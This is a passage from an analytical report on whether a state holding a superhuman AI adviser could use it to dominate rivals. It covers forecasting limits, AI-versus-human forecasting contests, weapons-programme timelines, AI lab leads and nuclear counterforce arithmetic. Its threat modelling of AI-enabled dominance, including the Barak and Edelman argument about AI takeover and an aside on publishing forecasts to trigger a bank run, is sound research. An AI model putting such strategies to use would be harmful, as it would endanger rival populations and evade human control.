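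Some holders can't lift the restriction to human execution, such as a company that rents access through a filter or a faction whose adviser gives only five-bit answers. A state that controls its own adviser can lift it for work done through computers by writing fairly ordinary software. For that work the restriction is a choice, and it slows the state down for as long as the state keeps it. The state would gain less by lifting it in shipyards and on the seabed, because an agent without robots would still need the same crews.

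## Limits on foresight in theory and in forecasting contests

An autonomous agent would let the ministry act faster, but speed is of limited use if the ministry can't predict the results of its actions. Dominating every rival would probably take years, during which allied governments would change, prototypes would fail and rivals would respond. An adviser that could foresee all this could plan the whole route to dominance in advance. But chaos, people's reactions to forecasts and opponents who act at random all limit foresight, and intelligence alone can't remove those limits.

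### Small errors that grow

In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting data grow roughly exponentially. The forecast horizon is about

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

where δ is the error in the starting data, Δ is the largest error the user can tolerate, and λ is the rate at which errors grow. If errors double every two days, λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. Data a million times more accurate would then add only ln(1,000,000)/0.35, or about 40 days, to the horizon. Data ten times more accurate would add less than a week.

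Thinking harder does little to shrink δ, which depends mainly on instruments. The adviser can correct a faulty model and recommend where to put the instruments, but people have to install them. Better data extends the forecast horizon more when errors grow slowly. If errors doubled every ten years, data ten times more accurate would add 33 years. Nobody has measured λ for a cabinet or an alliance, so we can't use the formula to calculate a horizon for a rival's behaviour.

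The meteorologist Edward Lorenz found a harsher limit in 1969, using a model atmosphere with motions of many sizes, in which errors grow faster in the smaller motions. More accurate data confine the first errors to smaller motions, so each improvement in the data extends the forecast by less than the one before. If an error takes four days to spread from motions 500 km across to motions 1,000 km across, and each halving of size cuts the time to 63% of what it was, as a standard theory of turbulence implies, then an error that starts in vanishingly small motions reaches the largest size in 4 + 2.5 + 1.6 + … = 4/(1 − 0.63) days, or just under 11, however good the data are. Lorenz estimated that motions the size of a cumulus cloud can be predicted for about an hour, ordinary weather systems for a few days and the largest motions for a few weeks. The result depends on how much energy the small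 motions carry, and there is no equivalent calculation for politics.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The fictional companies in Armstrong and O'Rourke's example earned more when investors read a good forecast, so the forecast had to allow for its own effect. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that a correct public forecast can exist even when people react to it. In Simon's election example, let p be the share of the vote that a published forecast gives a candidate, and f(p) the share the candidate receives after voters read it. If f is continuous, its graph starts on or above the line f(p) = p at 0% and ends on or below it at 100%, so it meets the line somewhere. A forecast at that point, which mathematicians call a fixed point, comes true.

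A forecast can be correct in this sense and still be nearly useless. Suppose a ministry prepares for a surprise attack in proportion to the forecast probability, p, and its preparation lowers the chance of attack to 0.8 − 0.6p. The only forecast that remains true after the ministry reads it is 50%, because 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. Even an adviser that understood the rival perfectly would have to give that answer. The minister would learn more by asking for the chance of attack under each policy, which is 20% if the ministry prepares fully and 80% if it does nothing.

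If the reaction to a forecast changes abruptly, there may be no fixed point. A rival that attacks only when the published chance of an attack is below 50% will make every forecast it reads wrong. There may also be several fixed points. If depositors withdraw their money when they expect others to, a forecast that 5% will withdraw and a forecast that 90% will withdraw could each come true. An advice-only actor could publish the 90% forecast to damage a rival's bank, so reactions to forecasts can add to its power as well as limit its foresight.

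In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues developed a general theory of performative prediction, their term for cases in which using a model changes the data it has to predict. They proved that repeatedly retraining the model on the changed data leads to a stable model if ε < γ/β, where ε measures how much the data change when the model changes, γ is a lower limit on how sharply the penalty for errors curves, and β is an upper limit on how quickly the slope of that penalty changes. If the penalty is the squared error, γ/β is 1. For the fictional companies ε is 0.6, so successive forecasts of 6, 7.8, 8.9 and 9.5 approach the correct 10.5. If ε were 1.2, each forecast would be further off than the last.

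A bank can retrain its lending model every month, but a government planning a surprise gets only one attempt. The government's adviser would have to use what it already knew about the people involved to predict how they would react.

### Opponents who act at random

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins a point if the coins match and loses one if they differ. Suppose a superhuman adviser advises the first player while the second tosses a fair coin. Whatever the adviser recommends, the expected gain is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0. Knowing everything about the opponent's habits would not help, because they don't affect the toss. If the opponent showed heads 60% of the time, the adviser could recommend heads every time, and the first player would win an average of 0.2 points per round. People are poor at inventing random sequences, so an opponent who wants to avoid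 being predicted should toss the coin.

A submarine captain could use dice in the same way. If the captain picks one of 100 patrol areas at random and the ministry can search five, it has a 5% chance of finding the submarine, however well its adviser understands the captain. But randomising protects only against prediction. If the adviser designs sensors that cover 90 areas, the chance rises to 90%. Even that may not be decisive, since one surviving missile submarine might be enough to deter an attack. Against ten submarines that hide independently, the ministry would have a 35% chance of finding them all (0.9¹⁰). It would need to cover 99 areas to raise this to 90%. Many targets, such as shipyards, can't hide this way because they can't move.

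### The case against superhuman strategy

Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that superior intelligence brings diminishing returns as plans reach further ahead. They were responding to the fear that an AI with its own long-term goals would overpower humanity, but their reasoning also applies to advice. They expect forecasting errors to grow with time until even the best forecaster reaches a limit, the forecast horizon. Extra skill helps most over medium time spans, as in weather forecasting, where the most computationally intensive models are useful from days to a few weeks ahead.

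Some researchers conclude that an AI engineer would have a much larger advantage over its human counterpart than an AI chief executive would. People can judge a bridge design or a computer program on its own merits, but they can't confidently judge a ten-year strategy before trying it. Long plans are also hard to learn by trial and error. If every action has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, only about 1 in 200 sequences of 50 actions reaches a result the system could learn from.

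Barak and Edelman cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests as evidence about human leaders. Doctors averaged 7.4, about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. Economists averaged 7, lawyers and judges 6.8, members of parliament 6.4 and mayors 6.2. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7, yet earned about three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leading companies and countries, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers.

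The scores are weaker evidence than they look. Chief executives averaged 5.8 in companies with 10 to 24 employees, 6.2 in those with 25 to 249 and 6.7 in larger ones, which would be expected if this skill mattered more in bigger organisations. Leaders also have to win elections or appointments, and they can hire economists. Barak and Edelman acknowledge that companies might do better with cleverer executives, although they doubt it, given what companies already pay executives. Differences among people are also weak evidence about a system far outside the human range.

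The Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, provides more relevant evidence because it compared forecasters' intelligence with their accuracy. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, more intelligent forecasters tended to be more accurate, but intelligence was far from the whole explanation. The best forecasters also knew more about politics, were more open-minded, worked in teams with training in probability, and spent longer on their forecasts. A superhuman adviser could have most of these advantages too.

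In a thought experiment, Barak and Edelman compare two ways of using AI to run a company. An AI adviser simulates the effects of decisions and suggests some of its own, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share, with reasons that people can follow, and humans then decide. An AI chief executive chooses a strategy that may have no short explanation, like a queen sacrifice in chess that only an enormous tree of moves and replies can justify. The company benefits only if it keeps following the strategy, and Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board would do so blindly. They see little or no evidence that such strategies work in the real world, where chance events soon make such elaborate calculations useless.

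If they are right, an advice-only actor loses little by leaving strategy to humans, but it can't rely on a master plan. Its advantage would have to come from things like designs and software. Barak and Edelman expect no system to dominate in that kind of contest because they imagine "all sides aided by advanced technology". Their conclusion doesn't apply to the hypothetical case, because there only one side has the superhuman engineer, at least until its lead runs out.

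### Replies to the case

Foresight is only one use of intelligence, and Barak and Edelman agree that AI could excel at hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A commenter on the essay questioned the distinction between short-term engineering and long-term leadership. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, but the outline's usefulness was far from obvious until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. Excellent research can therefore require a sense of what will be useful years later, and an adviser with that sense might also be good at some kinds of strategy.

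A planner can also steer towards situations that are easier to predict. A chess player who is ahead often exchanges pieces to reduce the chance of surprises, and a government might sign long contracts or strike while a rival's fleet is in port. It also helps to correct the plan frequently. If errors double every two days, they grow about a millionfold in 40 days. If staff take new measurements and revise the plan every four days, errors grow only fourfold between corrections. An advice-only actor can do this only if its people can measure, consult the adviser and act within four days.

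Another reader objected that an AI needs only one strategy that humans can't match, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that every possible strategy fails. An actor that tried 20 independent strategies, each with a 5% chance of success, would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. But one failed attempt could warn its rivals and let them block the rest. A decisive strategy would also have to defeat any alliance the rivals formed in response. The reader is right that chaos doesn't rule out such a strategy, but Barak and Edelman claim only that one is unlikely.

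### Human forecasts over years and decades

Few records show how quickly foresight fades in practice. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, looked into old long-range forecasts and found that many are too imprecise to score. The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided this problem by asking for probabilities of specific events. In his early exercises, which looked one to five years ahead, specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields. They also struggled to beat simple extrapolation when forecasting changes in leadership, policy and economic indicators. Accuracy fell as the events became more distant.

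Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, extended the test to 25 years. In 1988 and 1997 they asked forecasters which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked about secessions and border changes. They scored the answers with the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

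On nuclear weapons, specialists' errors averaged 0.034 and everyone else's 0.057. On borders, specialists did no better than the others, with average errors of 0.097 against 0.092. Errors grew with each extra year by about 0.002 on nuclear weapons and 0.005 on borders, so they were roughly 0.04 higher on nuclear weapons and 0.10 higher on borders for forecasts 25 years ahead than for forecasts five years ahead. Some of this increase is unavoidable, because more countries change in 25 years than in five, and it is easier to score well when hardly anything changes.

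The forecasters were also compared with a rule based on how often such changes would actually happen. Nuclear specialists beat it by a wide margin at both 10 and 25 years, and on border questions both groups beat it on average across the three periods. The human forecast horizon may therefore be longer than 25 years on some slow questions. As Tetlock and colleagues explain, a structural engineer can't tell when a house will slide down a hill but can estimate how fast the risk rises. A superhuman adviser could similarly help its owner by estimating, for example, which alliances were most likely to break up over a decade.

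This test was favourable because the researchers deliberately chose subjects that change slowly. It was also small, with only 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and India, Pakistan and North Korea were the only countries whose nuclear status changed. Subject knowledge doesn't always help over shorter periods either. In a tournament that began in 2022, 169 people answered questions about risks to humanity. Some were domain experts and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. The two groups did about equally well on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

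### AI against expert forecasters

The same institute runs ForecastBench, a contest that scores AI systems and people on questions about the future. Some questions ask about published data such as share prices, and others, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.117 for a leading language model of October 2024 and 0.102 for one of October 2025, still 0.017 behind the superforecasters. The institute's later *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the gap had nearly closed by July 2026, with the accuracy of several systems statistically indistinguishable from that of the superforecasters. For the first time, one of these systems ranked above the superforecasters'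 median forecast on market questions.

The superforecasters last answered questions in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on the newer ones. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that AI systems that keep improving had caught up with the past performance of people who were no longer competing. The institute agreed that its estimate becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

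*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared forecasts on market questions with the current market price, which is itself a forecast and is given to contestants. By 11 August 2026, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and 442 of those with enough results had done worse than the price. None, human or machine, had clearly beaten it after allowing for the number of tests. A government whose adviser did no better would have little advantage on such questions, because its rivals could look up the same price. But an adviser with good intelligence reports might be much further ahead on questions that no market prices, such as those about a secret weapons programme.

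The forecasting site Metaculus compares bots with people on the same questions at the same time. It separately combines the forecasts of the ten best bots and those of ten professional forecasters. The bot team's score is zero if the teams do equally well and negative if the professionals do better. In four contests from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, the bots scored between −8.9 and −20.03. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −1.25 for spring 2026, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for that summer. Neither of these last two gaps was statistically significant.

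Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in the spring contest, and four did so in the summer. The professionals were ahead on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Metaculus also found the bots slightly ahead on questions with numerical answers, although there were too few of these to be sure.

In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) argues that AI's main advantage is that it can do in half an hour research that would take a person a week. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, describes a bot that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question, and notes that language models can now solve important open problems in mathematics. At forecasting, they are only about level with professionals, which fits Barak and Edelman's prediction that AI would gain more in some fields than in others.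 But the bot team closed a gap of 20 points in about a year, which doesn't suggest a ceiling at the human level. If the best human forecasters are already close to the limit of what can be predicted, even a perfect forecaster would beat them only narrowly. The contests can't yet show whether they are that close. Contest questions also mostly look months ahead, while a plan for dominance would need years.

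### What happens at longer horizons

For events up to a few weeks away, better AI can improve forecasts more when the outcome is further off. *AlphaBet* (2026) compared training a forecasting system on one date before each event with training it on several. Using several dates cut the Brier score by 0.017 for forecasts made in the last three days, by 0.035 at three to seven days, by 0.051 at 7 to 14 days and by 0.072 at more than 14 days. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that some language models forecast better than prediction markets when the outcome was further off, but worse near the end because the markets incorporated news faster. Both results are compatible with Barak and Edelman's argument, since there is little left to work out just before an event.

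Over longer periods, more capable models sometimes forecast less accurately than weaker ones. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave as many as 29 language models the early weeks of 1,339 American measles outbreaks from 1928 to 1962 and asked for a range of probable case numbers. They calculated the rank correlation between general ability and accuracy, which is 1 if the most capable models are always the most accurate and −1 if they are always the least accurate. The correlation was 0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead, about zero at eight weeks and −0.41 at 20 weeks. In a computer strategy game about building empires, the correlation fell from 0.67 at the shortest horizon to −0.42 at the longest.

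The more capable models detected fast growth but projected it too far ahead, so their upper estimates were much too high when the growth stopped. They did better when the researchers used artificial data with steady growth and a similar crash. Identifying a possible turning point didn't always help. When forecasting Brazilian prices for the 1980s, one model mentioned that a currency reform might end hyperinflation, but still gave central estimates about seven million times too high.

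Merrill and colleagues also found that the usual yes-or-no questions hide this fault. A model that expects a million cases when there are 2,000 is still scored as correct if the question is whether there will be more than 1,000. The size of the error would matter to an advice-only actor, which has to decide how many factories or hospital beds to build. More reasoning did not fix the fault. Among models with reasoning switched on, the correlation at the longest horizon of the strategy game was even lower, at −0.56. But naming the disease corrected the fault for COVID-19, so a superhuman adviser would not necessarily have it. Still, the results show that progress on general tests doesn't guarantee better judgement about when growth will end, and the same mistake could plausibly occur in an arms race.

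### Forecasters with an AI adviser

An advice-only actor also needs people who can use a forecast. *Programming Prescience* (2026) cites earlier research in which people forecast better with AI than alone. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) put 78 people into 26 teams of three and gave 14 of the teams access to a language model. It reports that the abilities people brought with them predicted how well the teams with the model did, while the model's test scores did not. Some participants adopted the model's answer, some used it to check their own, and others reasoned back and forth with it. They chose these styles themselves, so the experiment can't show that one style caused better forecasts.

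Advice can also make a group perform worse even when it helps each member perform better. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) mentions research with this result, and a simple calculation shows how it could arise. If n forecasters each have an error variance of v, and any two errors have a correlation of r, the variance of their average is v(r + (1 − r)/n). For ten independent forecasters with v = 1, the variance of the average is 0.1. If advice cuts each person's variance to 0.6 but makes the errors correlate at 0.5, the variance of the average rises to 0.33, because shared mistakes don't cancel out. A cabinet with a superhuman adviser could avoid this loss by accepting the adviser's number, but it would then have no independent opinion to check that number against.

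De Neufville thinks producing accurate forecasts may now be easier than using them. Decision-makers can rarely decide what to do from a single probability, since they also need to know why an event is likely and what would change its chances. Asking human forecasters to examine every alternative is often too slow and expensive. A minister with a superhuman adviser could ask about a hundred possible treaties in an afternoon, although the answers would still depend on which treaties the minister thought of.

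## How far design advice shortens weapons and research programmes

Engineers can test a design soon after they receive it, so an adviser can be useful to them without seeing years ahead. How much time it saves depends on what else their programme involves. A weapons programme might need three years of design, four of testing and three of production. If a superhuman adviser made the design instant, the programme would take seven years instead of ten, making it about 1.43 times as fast. If the adviser's designs also halved the testing, it would take five years, making it twice as fast.

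Halving the testing is plausible, because a design that rarely fails needs fewer tests. Suppose a navy wants to be 95% sure that a new missile works at least 90% of the time. It needs 29 firings if they all succeed, because a missile that worked exactly 90% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of 29 successes in a row (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). If three firings fail, the navy needs 76 in total and must also find out what went wrong. But even a perfect missile needs 29 firings, unless the navy trusts the adviser's assurance that it is reliable enough.

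The adviser may save more time by finding a route with fewer steps. The ministry that wants to locate submarines might assume it needs a new seabed network. The adviser might reply that existing ocean buoys pick up most of the relevant noise, and that adding new software and better microphones would be enough. If that left one year of testing and a year and a half of production, the ministry would finish in a quarter of the original time.

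| Programme | Design (years) | Testing (years) | Production (years) | Total (years) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Instant design | 0 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 1.43 |
| Instant design, half the testing | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Shorter route | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 |

A shortcut like this depends on what already exists. If nobody had put buoys in the right part of the ocean, the adviser could only recommend building them.

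### Where the time goes in real programmes

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the usual example of a fast programme. The US Army set it up in August 1942 and exploded the first bomb in July 1945, 35 months later. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts its cost at 0.4% of American GDP. More than four-fifths of the money went on the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced uranium and plutonium, and only about 4% on the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs.

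Instant design would have saved little time on the uranium bomb. Its mechanism was so simple that Los Alamos never tested a complete bomb before the attack on Hiroshima, and the weapon was ready almost as soon as there was enough uranium to fill it. Advice about which approach to take could have helped more. The project's managers didn't know which method of making bomb material would work, so they built plants for several at once. In 1944 Los Alamos also discovered that plutonium from reactors would explode too early in the bomb it had planned, and had to reorganise around a much harder design. An adviser that knew all this in 1942 could have saved a great deal of labour, but people would still have had to build the chosen plant.

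MacAskill and Moorhouse use the Manhattan Project to illustrate the tenfold acceleration they expect from AI. In their sped-up version, the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the project begins. The first large reactor at Hanford took about a year to build, so at ten times the speed it would have taken roughly five weeks. An actor whose AI only gives advice would have to build the reactor in that time with human construction crews.

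Major American weapons now take much longer. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, covers 104 of the costliest military programmes. The 43 major programmes that had already delivered a first usable capability took an average of 132 months (11 years) to do so. Another 17 are expected to take an average of 149 months. These averages are for the most expensive weapons, and small drones or software can arrive far sooner.

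Some of the delays come from poor technical judgement, which a superhuman adviser could presumably correct. GAO blames immature technology, faulty software and bad test results, among other things. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered a fast-track scheme, meant to take five years, with technologies that weren't ready. An infantry fighting vehicle programme in the scheme took seven years to identify the technologies it depended on. The Navy cut a class of frigates from 20 ships to two after years of unstable design. The F-15EX fighter, which entered the scheme with mature technology, reached full production within five years. But it was a new version of an aircraft that had been flying since the 1970s, so it shows more about the time saved by a short route than by better design.

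But the department already receives advice on these problems. GAO has recommended better product development methods in reports since 2022, and the department agreed with many of the recommendations but did not fully carry them out. Better advice would not have helped much at that point. A government that believed it could dominate its rivals might act more urgently, as the United States did in 1942, and could overrule officials who obstructed the work. Yet the Manhattan Project took nearly three years even with that urgency, priority access to scarce materials and some of the world's best physicists.

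### Choosing the right experiments

Testing also takes less time if somebody chooses the tests well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill in a set-up similar to that of an advice-only actor. An AI model, the Researcher, could only describe experiments and interpret their results, while a second AI system, the Coder, ran the experiments. The Researcher worked on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting the data on which to train a language model. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one specialised AI chip.

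Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who gave their instructions to the same Coder and worked within the same limits. The researchers compared each model with the best human attempt at each problem. If that attempt needed 20 hours of computing to reach a certain score and the model needed 10, the model had a compute multiplier of 2. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

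If the same multiplier applied to the weapons programme, four years of testing would shrink to 1.7 years. If design were also instant, the whole programme would take 4.7 years, making it 2.1 times as fast. At the ends of the confidence interval, it would be 1.5 or 2.6 times as fast.

Weapons tests would probably gain less. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems whose results typically took less than ten minutes to score. When they hid the scoring method for four of the problems, as often happens in real research, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, though with only four problems the drop was not statistically significant. The quality of the models' final results has also improved more slowly than their efficiency, doubling about every 14.6 months.

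The experiment also tested whether research suffers when the system that chooses the experiments can't run them. Opus 4.8, an earlier model, had a multiplier of 0.84 as a Researcher instructing the Coder and 0.80 when it wrote and ran everything itself. The difference was not significant, so working through an intermediary added no measurable computing time, although it nearly doubled the bill for using the models. This is encouraging for an advice-only actor, with the major caveat that the intermediary was another capable AI agent. Human programmers might need just as few experiments but would take longer to set up each one.

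The experts were still better at judging whether an improvement was real. The strongest of them first measured how much results varied from run to run, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check. A missile programme that can afford only a few dozen firings would need an adviser that is better at telling real improvements from chance variation.

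Jaffe and Sherburn also examined 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a component that was new to the research literature. The human submissions had none either. Most submissions combined known methods, and the models' recent gains seem to come from combining them more skilfully. A weapon that no rival anticipates might need something more original.

TasteVal also supplied the problems, and today's models seem weaker at choosing problems to work on. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, report that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Anthropic also tested how well its model Fable 5 and human researchers could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Fable 5 agreed with the verdict of experienced researchers 60% of the time, while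 other human researchers agreed about 77% of the time. A superhuman adviser would by definition choose problems better than people do, but progress in planning experiments is weak evidence that such an adviser is close.

### Ideas that wait for tests

Many scientists who use today's AI say testing has become a bigger obstacle. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. In a 40-hour week, that would let them do the same work about 1.2 times as fast. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Peter Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026) also reports that 44% of them thought their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as physical experiments or data collection. The survey relied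 on the scientists' impressions and did not measure their output, and its recruitment through online panels may have attracted frequent AI users.

Checking also uses up some of the time saved. Among the scientists who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of it checking what the AI had produced, and 46% spent more than a quarter. Hall notes that a mathematical proof can be checked with formal rules, but a laboratory has to make a protein and test it in a living system to find out what it does. *Conjecture Machines* (2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, calls validation the biggest question that AI-generated ideas raise for policymakers and science funders.

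The gains could be much larger in fields that need few physical steps. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analyses 207,000 research sessions and uses an economic model to explore how far AI might speed up research. According to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the report (2026), output in statistics and computer science would about double with current abilities, and would rise as much as 15- or 16-fold if AI automated every step that isn't physical. The report presents these figures as scenarios, not forecasts. By the simple formula for time saved, a fifteenfold gain is possible only if the remaining steps take up no more than a fifteenth of the work, but testing and production take up seven-tenths of the ten-year weapons programme.

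Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested analysing such limits in terms of the "marginal returns to intelligence" in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). The phrase refers to how much extra intelligence helps when other factors, such as the speed of experiments and the supply of data, stay the same. He thought these factors would hold AI back at first but that it would increasingly find ways around them, and he predicted that biology could make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years.

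Two of his examples suggest how. Clinical trials are slow partly because many drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. The number needed falls with the square of the effect, so a drug twice as effective needs only a quarter as many patients. The other example is CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria. Biologists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Someone who had seen the possibility earlier could have saved decades without speeding up any experiments.

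Economists have been more cautious. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued that growth may depend on whatever is essential but hard to improve. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, apply the same reasoning to research, where gains in some tasks may have little effect if other essential tasks remain slow. If a share s of the work becomes x times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole becomes

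1 / (s/x + 1 − s)

times as fast. With design at 30% of the work, a tenfold improvement in design speeds up the programme 1.37 times, a hundredfold improvement 1.42 times and an infinite one 1.43 times. So a merely excellent adviser would provide nearly all the benefit of a perfect one, unless the perfect one could also reduce the other 70%.

Amodei argues that greater intelligence does reduce the other 70%, by finding better drugs and shorter routes. His view is compatible with the economists' formula, because he expects this reduction to take time and the formula describes the period before it happens. But an advice-only actor lacks that time. Amodei also imagined AI that could operate laboratory equipment and robots through a computer, so his forecast assumes more than advice.

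### Conversion time against the lead

To dominate its rivals, the holder has to finish its project before they can counter it. Let C be the conversion time, L the lead and R the time rivals need to build a countermeasure once they have an adviser of similar quality. The condition is

C < L + R

and L + R − C is the length of the window in which the new capability works and rivals have no answer to it. If the countermeasure takes as long to build as the weapon did, the window is exactly as long as the lead. The holder would then have to disarm or subdue every rival within that time.

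Current leads in AI are short. AI researcher Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) estimated that the best model anyone can download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

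If rivals could respond at once, a holder with a lead of three to seven months would have to complete an average major American weapon 19 to 44 times as fast as now, or a Manhattan Project 5 to 12 times as fast as the original. If rivals need time to respond, the holder can take longer. With a six-month lead, the five-year programme with instant design and half the testing would succeed only if rivals needed more than four and a half years after the lead ended to counter the weapon.

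Software is the main exception. A hostile program could be ready within days of the answer, and people already find software flaws faster than they fix them, so R could easily be longer than C.

A secret adviser's lead might be much longer than the published gaps. Competitors can study a public model and train their own on its answers, but they couldn't do this with a secret one. They might not even know such a system was possible. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* predicts that people will be slow to recognise a superintelligence once it exists. The holder could also ask its adviser how to improve the next version, which would extend the lead if the holder's researchers could carry out the experiments faster than their rivals.

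The lead may also be shorter, because Raschka and Epoch AI compared downloadable models with commercial ones and left out systems that rivals keep secret. A state with its own secret system might be only weeks behind. If spies stole the adviser, the lead would last only until the thief had the computers to run it. So although the published gaps are a reasonable starting point for a company competing in the open, they are a poor guide to a contest between two secret government projects.

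### A rival's nuclear weapons

Finishing first would still not be enough if a rival could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage only if it met two conditions. It would have to increase military capability extremely rapidly, since rivals could keep pace with gradual improvement, and it would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. They note that the United States might win an all-out war with China but isn't willing to risk the destruction of a major American city to do so.

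Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue adversaries with cyberweapons or advanced drones while their nuclear deterrents still worked. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would have upset the nuclear balance, for instance by exposing every submarine and mobile launcher. Only the strategic monopoly is a decisive strategic advantage in the full sense. Hendrycks and colleagues present these weapons as possibilities and don't estimate how long people would need to build them.

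RAND, an American research organisation, has also taken the possibility seriously. The Washington Times (2025) reported that RAND's Jim Mitre had warned a Senate committee that a "decisive wonder weapon" could suddenly emerge from advanced AI. Later that year RAND published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Its contributors include James Fearon, the political scientist who doubts that even a superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures to such schemes.

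*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* suggests that genius has fewer chances to win wars outright than people might expect, but speed could still be decisive. Its examples of wonder weapons include a cyberattack that completely disarms an enemy, sensors that reveal an enemy's nuclear arsenal, and AI that outthinks and outfights people on the battlefield. An actor limited to AI advice could not use AI to fight at machine speed, but it could prepare the cyberattack or the sensors in advance.

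Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, is more confident that AI-assisted research could make a disarming strike practical. Pimpale requires the attacker to disable all other states' arsenals at the same time and suffer no unacceptable damage in return. Suppose those states have 300 launchers, each able to destroy a city. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker needs a 99.965% chance of destroying each one (0.9^(1/300)), if the outcomes are independent. A missile defence that stopped nine out of ten surviving missiles would lower this to about 99.65%, but the attacker would have to build the defence as well.

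No government could confirm that its plan was that reliable. Being 95% sure of a 99.965% success rate would take about 8,500 flawless trials, by the same reasoning that gave 29 firings for the missile. The government could test parts of the plan, perhaps by tracking its own submarines, but it couldn't rehearse the whole strike against a rival's forces. Its leaders would have to risk their cities on the adviser's calculation. A fault shared by every weapon, such as a wrong assumption about how a rival protects its communications, could leave hundreds of launchers intact.

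Katzke and Futerman think that a nuclear power facing the loss of its deterrent might strike first at data centres and chip factories, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

None of these responses requires a superhuman adviser, so the holder's lead does not protect against them. If a rival is able to respond, the holder has only the time it takes the rival to notice the project and do so. Sabotage may take months to prepare, but a government that already has missile submarines can send more of them to sea within days.

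## Game experiments with a strong adviser and a weaker player

Researchers can compare how people play a board game with and without a superhuman adviser, a comparison nobody can run with an arms race. Computer programs have played chess and Go better than any human for years, so the adviser in those games is superhuman, though only at one narrow skill. Researchers can also use the programs to measure how much each move lowers a player's chance of winning. They can have the weaker player make the moves, which puts that player in much the same position as an advice-only actor.

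### A strong engine with a weak partner

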